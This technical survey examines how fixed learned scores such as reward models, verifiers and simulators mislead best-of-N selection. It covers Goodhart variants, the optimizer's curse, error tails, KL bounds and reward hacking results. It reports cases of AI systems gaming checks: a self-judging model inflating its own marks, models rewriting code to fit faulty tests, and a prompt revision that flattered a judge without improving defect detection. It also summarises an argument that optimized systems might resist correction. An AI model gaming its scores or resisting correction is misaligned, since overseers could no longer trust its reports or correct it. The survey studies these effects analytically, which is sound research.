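# What happens when a fixed learned score guides a long series of decisions

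## Learned scores that guide choices without being trained on

A language model can write many answers to the same question, some better than others. Developers often have the model write several answers, use a second model, called a reward model, to score each one, and show the user only the answer with the highest score. They build the reward model by collecting pairs of answers, asking people which answer in each pair they prefer, and fitting a neural network that predicts those preferences by giving each answer a single number.

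The parts of this system have names that also apply to other systems. The *true objective* is what the user wants, here a correct and helpful answer. The system cannot measure this while choosing, so it uses the reward model's output as a substitute. This output is a *learned score*, or proxy, meaning a number from a model fitted to data. The language model that writes the candidates is the *base policy*, where "policy" means anything that produces outputs or actions with certain probabilities. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system selects for a high score. Here it increases with the number of candidates, so keeping the best of 100 answers applies more pressure than keeping the best of four. Keeping the best of N candidates is called *best-of-N*.

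Other fields also use learned scores to guide choices. A *verifier* scores solutions, such as proofs or programs, and a process verifier also scores unfinished ones. A *value function* estimates how well things will end from a given state, such as a chess position, and a planner uses it to decide which moves to explore. A *surrogate* replaces a costly measurement, so that a laboratory can rank a thousand designs and build only a few. Any of these scores may be *fixed*, meaning that its parameters do not change while the system uses it to make decisions. Its mistakes then stay the same too, and each decision gives the system another chance to act on one of them.

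### Guiding a choice and training on a reward

A reward model can also be used for training, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used reward models both to train a language model and to choose among its answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Training adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers inside its network, to make high-scoring answers more probable. If the reward model overrates long answers, the trained model writes longer answers to every later question, and the next round of training starts from that model. Best-of-N leaves the weights unchanged. It may return a needlessly long answer to one question, but the same language model answers the next question, without having learned to exploit the reward model's error.

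That protects later answers but not the current one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that, even without any learning, a single best-of-N call can exploit a scorer if one bad candidate gets an undeservedly high score.

Selection is also limited to the answers the base policy produces. Suppose the base policy writes some overrated kind of bad answer once in 1,000 tries. The chance that at least one turns up among N draws is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N, which is about 1% for ten draws and 63% for 1,000. Best-of-N can make no answer more than N times as probable as it was under the base policy. This limit applies to good answers too, so *coverage*, the probability that the base policy gives to good answers, matters. Where coverage is poor, even a perfect score doesn't help, because there are no good answers to select. Training has no such limit, since repeated weight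 updates can make a behaviour common even if the base policy almost never produced it.

How much protection this gives depends on how much the proposer is allowed to change. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026) describes a search in which a language model rewrote parts of a document-retrieval system, guided by trial runs on a model with 1 million parameters instead of the real one with 1 billion. The trial run is not a learned score, but it guided the search as one would. Once the search could also rewrite the training objective, all five programs it produced scored better than the starting system in the trial run but worse on the real task, though five is a small sample.

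Guiding a proposer with a score is harder to distinguish from training it when the proposer is given its past scores. Many automated search systems work this way. In *EvoX*'s (2026) formal description, an evaluator returns a score for each candidate, often with logs or comments, and the search builds the language model's next prompt from a database of earlier attempts. The proposals shift towards whatever scored well, even though the model's weights don't change.

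Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model act as both author and judge while revising college application essays over five rounds. The judge gave comments and marks out of ten, and human annotators marked the same essays separately. With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks began close to the human ones but ended well above them, and the human marks fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the dialogue stayed close to the human marks, so the gap came from the shared history. When author and judge saw different amounts of history, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and human marks rose again towards the end. The judge's weights were fixed, but its score was not quite fixed, because it also read the dialogue and its standards could drift along with the essays.

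The weakness persists in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) gave them faulty test cases as feedback on their code and found a considerable number of cases in which they changed their programs to fit the wrong tests. An exploit can also persist in a stored prompt. Wahi reports that in one production system, an automatic prompt revision adopted the vocabulary a judge model favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change. Anyone can read such a prompt, unlike a set of weights, but until someone does, the exploit applies to every later input.

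### Three claims about misleading scores

The claim that "the score eventually misleads" can mean three things, and writers often treat evidence for one as if it proved another. Let S(N) be the average score of the option chosen from N candidates, and let Q(N) be that option's average true value.

1. The score inflates. *Score inflation* is the gap S(N) − Q(N), and the claim is that it grows with pressure.
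2. True quality stops rising. Beyond some N, further candidates leave Q(N) where it was.
3. True quality falls. Beyond a *turning point*, Q(N) drops while S(N) is still going up.

Inflation alone can be harmless. Wahi gives the simplest case, a score equal to the true value plus a positive constant. The score is always too high but ranks all options correctly, so choosing by it never does harm. The example also shows why the raw gap between score and true value is a poor measure of harm, since it depends on the score's units and zero point. Subtracting the gap that already existed under the base policy leaves the part that selection added.

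A robotics experiment by Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, contains all three outcomes. A fixed robot policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences at each decision, and a physics simulator picked one. The researchers put errors into the simulator on purpose, so they could score every chosen action a second time with the errors removed. (The score was thus a faulty simulation and not a learned model.)

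- Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, against 49.8% with an error-free simulator. Search still paid, only less than it should have.
- In placing a frying pan, going from five candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true reward of the same actions stayed near zero.
- In handing over a soda can, safe completion fell from 50% to 10% over the same range.

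The researchers singled out the last two tasks for showing the effect strongly, and each percentage for those tasks is based on ten attempts. The average over all tasks is the better guide to what usually happened.

Theory also doesn't imply that quality always falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for best-of-N and a family of similar methods, under certain conditions on the score, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline throughout, depending on how the score's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the score as the true value plus an error. In that model, normally distributed errors do only mild harm, but if extreme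 errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, higher scores among the top-scoring options go with lower quality.

If the score is merely inflated, the chosen option may still be the best one available, but the score overstates how good it is. That is tolerable for someone who only wants the best available answer, but dangerous for someone who needs to know whether a robot's next movement is safe enough. If quality plateaus, further optimization wastes computing time. If quality falls, the remedy is to optimize the score less strongly or to use *pessimism*, which means lowering or capping the score where it is uncertain so that doubtful options are not chosen.

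### Measuring the pressure

The number of candidates is an awkward unit for comparing best-of-N with other ways of pursuing a score, so researchers usually convert it into a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Selection changes the probability of each answer by some factor relative to the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that factor over the answers the system returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72.

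For best-of-N the divergence from the base policy is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula can be derived by giving each possible answer a rank u, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N has a rank below t only if all N candidates do, which happens with probability t^N, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that factor, log N + (N − 1)·log u, over the selected answers. Log u averages −1/N over those answers, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

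At N = 10 it gives about 1.4 nats, typically about a fourfold increase in probability. At N = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, or roughly a 370-fold increase. Pressure in this sense grows slowly with N. Gao and colleagues' largest run used 60,000 candidates and reached only about 10 nats.

Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way. The formula is close to the true divergence when the base policy rarely gives the same answer twice, but it can be far off otherwise. If only two answers exist, each with probability one half, best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, about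 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

The divergences add up over a series of decisions. In the longest episodes of Khattar and colleagues, a robot makes 40 choices in a row, each among 75 candidates. It diverges from the base policy by at most 3.3 nats per choice, but by up to 133 nats over the episode. Modest selection at every step can therefore produce a sequence far from anything the base policy would have done alone.

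Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because they found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-N for comparable changes in quality. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect.

Within one method it is useful, and it allows an exact statement about when quality must stop rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a world in which the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The only information about these values is a set of M pairwise comparisons, and any given answer suits a given question with probability p. They prove that the average gain over the base policy cannot exceed

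σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence. As long as K is the smaller term, more pressure can buy more quality, with diminishing returns. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), the ceiling depends on the data alone. The comparisons contain only so much information about which answers are good, and no amount of further selection can extract more. The theorem limits the gain of any method that uses the data; whether a particular score then levels off or does harm is a separate matter.

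### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are too broad to give specific predictions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the effect.

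- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets tall players who are on average less good than their height suggested.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.
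- In causal Goodhart, the chooser's own intervention breaks the link. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong slows the wind.
- In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures, so a fixed score can produce both, but their effects differ. Gao and colleagues point out that if a score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would lag behind the score but keep rising with it. In their experiments, true quality rose and then fell, which such noise cannot explain, and they attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn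 that longer is better without limit, and strong selection then favours answers far longer than any in that data. They set adversarial failure aside because their GPT-3-generation models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the trends they measured might not hold for more capable models.

### When the options change and when the world changes

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a score was fitted on and the cases it is applied to. The chooser can cause it by moving to unusual options. *Janus* (2026) gives an example from protein design, in which a predictor was fitted to sequences close to the natural form of green fluorescent protein. As a search moved away from those sequences, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. This happened because the search had reached proteins about which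 the predictor had learned little, not because the search made any protein dimmer.

People and institutions can also react to the decisions, which changes later cases. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model rates them as risky, which makes default more likely. Reactions can also make a prediction wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers and so defeats itself. Formally, a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of cases, D(θ), and is judged by its accuracy on that distribution. The usual response is to retrain on fresh data and deploy again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this cycle converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the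 distribution responds weakly enough to the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extended the convergence result to strong reactions, provided that some part of the signal stays stable and the retraining is suitably regularised. In the basic framework, D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, so a score that is never retrained shifts the distribution once, and the distribution then stays the same. When a search keeps looking for higher values of a fixed score, the cases don't settle in this way, because each step can take the search further from the data the score was trained on.

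## Why the highest-scoring option is usually overrated

A score can be right on average for every option and still be too high, on average, for the option with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows such advice should expect the chosen projects to fall short of their estimates on average, even if the consultants aren't biased towards optimism.

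The proof is short. Give each option i a true value v_i and a score s_i = v_i + x_i, where the error x_i averages zero. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option that is truly best. Then

s_w − v_w ≥ s_w − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b.

The first step holds because v_b is at least v_w, and the second because s_w is at least s_b. The right-hand side is the error of option b, which is the same option whatever the scores are, so it averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero unless b always gets the top score. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in this form, which holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

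In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option is worth exactly zero and the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. The winner among three options then scores 0.85 on average, and the winner among ten scores 1.54, all of it error. The effect shrinks when the options really differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's score is 0.54 too high on average. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* it (2007) put down to a mistake in the simulation.)

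The curse comes from errors that differ between the options, not from errors they all share. If every plan for an oil field rests on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess pushes all the estimates in the same direction, so choosing the highest one doesn't select for that error.

### The normal case in numbers

Suppose now that the true values vary as well. Value and error are independent, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2. Since value and error contribute equally to it, an option with score s is worth s/2 on average. (In general the fraction is the variance of the value divided by the variance of the score.)

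| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Half of the winner's score is inflation. As the number of options, N, grows, the inflation and the true value both grow without limit, roughly in proportion to √(log N). So the first of the three claims about misleading scores holds here, but the other two fail because quality neither levels off nor falls. A search with the noisy score needs about 250,000 options to match what a perfect score gets from 1,000.

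Halving every score would remove the inflation without changing which option scores highest. Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, combining each estimate with a prior expectation of the option's value. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the probability distributions this requires. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 4 with error variance 3 implies an expected true value of 1, while a score of 3 with error variance 1 implies 1.5, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

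### Errors with thicker tails

The normal distribution is a favourable case because its tail is thin, so values become rare very quickly as they get more extreme. A very high score can come from a good option with a moderate error or a poor option with a huge one. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer huge errors are than moderate ones.

In a small example, one option in ten is good and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. A good option scores s if its error is s − 1, and a bad one if its error is s. The share of good options at that score therefore depends on how much more likely an error of s − 1 is than an error of s. The table compares a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x of at least 1).

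| Score | Good options, normal error | Good options, exponential error | Good options, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 27% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 13% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 23% | 11% |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so an option that scores 10 is almost certainly good. If they are exponentially distributed, each additional unit of error is always 2.7 times rarer, and a higher score gives no further information about the option's quality. If they follow a power law, an error of 30 is almost as common as an error of 29. An extreme score is then evidence only of an extreme error, which is as likely for a bad option as for a good one.

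With the power-law error, best-of-N produces all three outcomes as N grows. A random pick is good 10% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of six or seven candidates raises that to about 23%, but the rate falls to 13% with 100 candidates and 11% with 1,000. Meanwhile, the average score of the chosen candidate rises from about 6 with ten candidates to 56 with 1,000.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern is general when true values are bounded and errors are independent of them. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the selected option approaches the best possible value if errors are normal, and levels off above the average if they are exponential-type. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential, the value returns to the average expected without selection.

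*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* had worked out several of these cases earlier, measuring both the average value of the top-scoring options and the correlation between score and value among them. For true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, its formula puts the plateau at 0.90 if the exponential error has mean 0.1, and at 0.58, barely above the average of 0.5, if the mean is 1. With power-law errors, the average value first rises, then drops sharply, and the correlation turns negative along the way. This happens because the larger a power-law error has to be to clear a bar, the more it tends to overshoot. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to clear a high bar, so it tends to clear the bar by more. Among the options above the bar, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

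If true values also follow a power law and extreme values are more common than extreme errors, the score becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are more common, stricter selection eventually does harm, though in one of the paper's simulations the harm appeared only when selection kept about one option in four million. The paper also reports that, in numerical calculations, log-normal errors seemed to make quality fall and then rise to a new high. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers log-normal errors and shows that quality approaches the average as selection becomes extreme, so any such second rise must end.

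A low correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options can be a misleading warning sign. When values and errors are both normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but the average true value of the selected options keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider true values that have no upper limit. They model selection as keeping only options whose score exceeds a threshold, and they raise that threshold indefinitely. If the errors are independent and their tail is thinner than any exponential, the average true value of the surviving options grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of the true values is sufficiently thinner, the survivors' average returns to the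 average of all options. They use "catastrophic" to mean that selection achieves nothing, not that it does worse than chance, which is impossible under independence. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on the same model, leaves the proof of that impossibility as an exercise. The idea is that a better option can reach any given score with a smaller error, so it is always at least as likely to pass.

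Heavy tails also weaken the KL divergence as a safeguard. Kwa and colleagues take the rare outputs that score above t and raise their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Since each scores more than t, the average score goes up by about c. The divergence this adds shrinks to zero as t grows, because under a heavy tail these outputs are not rare enough to keep it large. A policy can therefore stay arbitrarily close to the base policy and get a far higher average score without being any better. This proves that such policies exist, but not that any actual method would find them. With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score.

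### When the error depends on the true value

All but the last of these results assume that errors are equally large and equally frequent for good and bad options. A reader commenting under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this implausible because a score usually fails in particular situations. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more dolls than people. The post itself concedes that ambitious plans are probably harder to judge than modest ones.

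Even normally distributed errors can do damage when their size depends on the true value. Gui and colleagues prove that, in this case, as selection gets stronger, the winner's true value approaches whichever value has the widest errors. The logarithm of the chance that a normal error with standard deviation σ reaches a high score s falls roughly as s²/(2σ²). A wider error changes this s² term, while a higher true value changes only a term in s, so error width matters more at high scores. If the worst options have the widest errors, strong selection picks a winner that is worse than a random choice. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, quality fell in this way even though the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

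Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers have the higher mean score, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w against σ_c. The top score among n answers from a normal distribution is about μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two top scores equal gives the number of candidates at which the wrong answers catch up:

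n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With means one point apart and standard deviations half a point apart, the turning point n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only a quarter of a point, n* is about 3,000. So a modest change in the spread of the scores can determine whether anyone ever reaches the turning point. The formula gives only the rough scale of n*.

Unbiased scoring doesn't prevent overrating. *On Goodhart's law* constructs a case in which the scoring error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, yet the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. In that case, worse options have errors with thicker tails.

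Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence directly and find that it matters little in one setting and a great deal in another. Let value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The true value behind a high score m is then about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

which keeps rising with m as long as the value varies more than the error does. In their other setting the error is heavy-tailed and the lowest-value options tend to have the largest errors. Selection then drives the true value to its minimum. It gets there faster when the error's tail is thinner, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would lead one to expect. Knowing how thick the tail is therefore doesn't settle the matter without knowing which options the extreme errors fall on.

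### What is known about real reward models

A reward model's errors can't be measured without knowing the true values, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores instead. They gave 30,000 random strings of text to two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They also had Starling score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the model-written texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that returned the best one 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the base policy to gain 0.026 points of reward, far less than plain selection gains for the same divergence. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed too. By their theorem, light-tailed errors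 that are independent of the true value can't produce the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

The shape of the score distribution is weak evidence for another reason. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues point out, so squeezing an unlimited score into the range from 0 to 1 removes its tail but doesn't change which option it picks. The result depends on how good the top-ranked options really are, which the researchers measured on tasks where they could check the answers. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers to each question. For each of the 65 combinations, they compared the answers in the top eighth of the scores with the average answer.

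In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth was worse than average, and all six were on the same set of programming problems. With one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy. For one of these, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the drop was 16.5 points. This appears to be the model whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly normally distributed. The spread of a model's top scores, measured without checking any answers, was worse than guessing at predicting where fewer candidates would help. The proportion of pairs a model ranked correctly was about as good a predictor as the researchers' own measure of the top of the ranking.

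Yano and colleagues had six recent reward models score 10,000 answers each to mathematics and programming problems. Right answers had higher average scores throughout, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, a combination that leads to a turning point in accuracy. Accuracy rose and then fell in some settings and levelled off in others.

The form of a reward model's input can also affect whether choosing from more candidates lowers accuracy. In a separate test by Gui and colleagues, one reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both question and answer, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and did not clearly fall after that. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by six points. Accuracy did not clearly fall when the question was hidden but the usual chat format was kept, so the missing question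 alone can't explain the result.

Heavy tails don't always have a visible effect within the range that people use. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that added heavy-tailed noise to a reward model and penalised departures from the base policy. Quality, as judged by a reference reward model, still rose with the noisy score throughout the range tested. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) instead assumes a normal tail, which is thin, to predict how much additional candidates will gain.

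All these measurements can miss faults that only matter when there are more candidates than were tested. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores hardly affects the choice until there are about 100 candidates, and one confined to the top millionth hardly affects it until there are about a million. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a finite set of answers cannot guarantee that quality will keep rising with a larger set.

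### An argument for limiting optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these theorems to call for a "principled limit" on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They focus on training, but their formal model, which keeps only the top fraction of scores, describes selection more closely. Their argument has six steps, some better supported than others.

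1. Training never fully achieves its objective. The shortfall splits exactly into parts due to limited models, limited data and limited computation. That these parts are above zero in practice is an empirical claim, and a safe one.
2. The objective differs from what the developer wants. Maier and colleagues argue this from the vagueness of human preferences. It is not a theorem, but few would dispute it.
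3. Strong optimisation can turn such a difference into a loss of true value. This is proved for particular families of distributions, as they acknowledge.
4. For general-purpose systems, a loss is the plausible default. This is an assumption. They reason that errors can grow in the many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained, but they measure no tails.
5. Nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. This is an argument and not a proof.
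6. Past the turning point, capable systems escape human control. This step needs the further assumption that most goals give a system reason to acquire resources and resist correction.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. The theorems don't support Maier and colleagues' claim that avoiding the harmful case requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. With independent normal values and errors, stronger selection keeps improving quality even if the errors vary far more than the values. With bounded values and exponential errors, the error has the thicker tail, but quality levels off rather than falling. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second setting, a thinner tail can even speed up the damage. In the measurements on reward models, many more combinations lacked a harmful top end than had one, at least up to 32 candidates.

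The fifth step is too strong where people can check the answers. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a cap on the number of candidates, and in the six failing combinations the caps raised accuracy on the other half by about nine points. This test isn't available for goals that nobody can check, such as whether advice will serve someone well over many years. Even for checkable goals, it doesn't test how well a cap works under stronger selection than the data covered.

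## Picking the best of many complete answers

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N complete answers. Stiennon and colleagues introduced it for summaries in 2020, Cobbe and colleagues applied it to school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), and Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 how quality rose and then fell as N grew. Developers still use it widely to answer users and to prepare training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, notes that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the score's errors.

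Using the theorems about error tails requires knowing how the errors are distributed. A developer usually knows much less, perhaps only how accurate the score is on typical answers.

### What an average error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much quality selection can lose when only the average error is known. They measure the score's error as

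ε² = the average of (score − true value)² over answers from the base policy.

They also need a measure of coverage. Let π be the base policy and π* a better policy that one would like to match. The coverage coefficient is

C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y from π*.

A large C means poor coverage, because the base policy rarely gives the answers that π* gives. If answers are either right or wrong and the base policy is right with probability p, π* can be the base policy with its wrong answers removed. Every right answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. For example, a base policy that is right 1% of the time has a coverage coefficient of 100.

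Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there is a problem with these values of C and ε on which the method falls short of π* by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

With a coverage coefficient of 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the loss is at least 0.25, a quarter of the scale if true values run from 0 to 1. The theorem requires the coverage coefficient to be at least 16. Drawing more candidates doesn't help, because the score lacks the information needed to choose better.

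A small example shows why. Suppose 99% of the base policy's answers are worth 0.5 and score 0.5. The other 1% also score 0.5, but they are either all worth 1 or all worth 0. The score's root-mean-square error is only 0.05, because errors on rare answers hardly affect the average. No method can tell the two cases apart, since the scores and probabilities are the same in both. Always picking the rare answers loses 0.5 if they are worthless, and never picking them loses 0.5 if they are excellent. Picking them half the time loses 0.25 in either case.

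This is a worst case, and most real problems are probably easier. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may be a needlessly pessimistic way to describe a score.

### Why best-of-N can get worse

For best-of-N itself, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of the order of

C · log(1/ε)/N + √N · ε,

if true values run from 0 to 1. The first term is the risk of not having drawn a good answer yet, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the cost of the score's errors, and it grows. It follows from the fact that best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as probable. The mean squared error among the chosen answers can therefore be at most N times what it was under the base policy, and its square root at most √N times.

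The best N balances the two terms, giving a guaranteed loss of about (Cε²)^(1/3), whereas the best possible method achieves about (Cε²)^(1/2). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these losses are 0.22 and 0.10. Best-of-N does worse because raising N finds better answers but also lets rarer errors in the score affect the choice.

The loss in the second term can actually occur. For any error ε up to 0.25 and any sufficiently large N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N loses about √N · ε, up to logarithmic factors. Their construction puts the errors on answers so rare that they turn up only when N is large. The problem may be different for each N, so the theorem doesn't imply that quality falls on every problem.

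The threshold is easy to see in a simpler case. Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time. Once in 1,000 tries it writes a "trap", a wrong answer that scores higher than any correct one. The score ranks everything else properly. Best-of-N then succeeds if the batch contains at least one correct answer and no trap, which happens with probability

0.999^N − 0.899^N.

The chance that the selected answer is correct is 10% with one candidate and 65% with ten. It peaks at 95% with about 45 candidates, then falls to 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. If correct answers and traps score about 1 and all other answers score 0, the score's root-mean-square error is only about 0.03. An accuracy test on a few hundred typical answers could easily miss the problem.

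When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible guarantee. The gap between the two exponents appears when π* makes some answers far more likely than the base policy does, but here π* makes every right answer more likely by the same factor, 1/p. Choosing N is difficult because the turning point can differ from one question to the next and can't be found from the scores alone.

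### The GSM8K experiment

Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of short school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem with each of several language models, then repeatedly drew smaller batches and used a reward model to choose an answer from each batch. With one of the reward models, the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high.

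The table gives the change in accuracy with 8,192 candidates, as a percentage of the accuracy of a single random answer.

| Base policy | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-based (2B) | Llama-based (3B) | ARMO-RM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |

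For all four base policies, choosing among 8,192 candidates with OASST gave lower accuracy than using a single candidate, and each loss was more than twice its standard error. With the other three reward models, accuracy stayed above the single-candidate level. The pattern was similar on college-level questions and harder mathematics. Accuracy with OASST ended below the single-candidate level in five of seven combinations, although only one of those losses was clearly larger than the noise. With the other reward models, it ended above that level in all 21 combinations.

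A curve that ends above its starting point may still have peaked higher and then fallen. Some of the curves rose throughout, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers in those cases were closer to what the reward model had learned to judge.

### One turning point, several or none

These theorems limit the loss but don't describe the shape of the curve. Khalaf and colleagues do so in a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which applies to methods where more pressure consistently favours higher-scoring answers. Best-of-N meets this condition because going from 10 candidates to 20, for example, multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that increases with its score. They conclude that true quality changes direction at most once as pressure increases, so it either rises steadily, rises and then falls (which they call reward hacking), falls and then rises (reward grokking)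 or falls steadily.

The title is therefore misleading. Steady improvement is one of the permitted outcomes, and nothing in the theorem makes a fall inevitable.

In one of their examples, true quality reaches its maximum of 1 at the 92nd percentile of the score and drops to zero at the very top. With N candidates, the average quality of the chosen answer is then proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)). This average is 0.19 with one candidate, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 with 100.

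Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true quality, which is too broad. If the trap example also includes a correct answer that appears once in a million tries and scores higher than the trap, accuracy still reaches 95% with 45 candidates and falls to about 1% with 10,000, but it then climbs back to 63% with a million, so it changes direction twice. The gap in the proof is that it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with the pressure.

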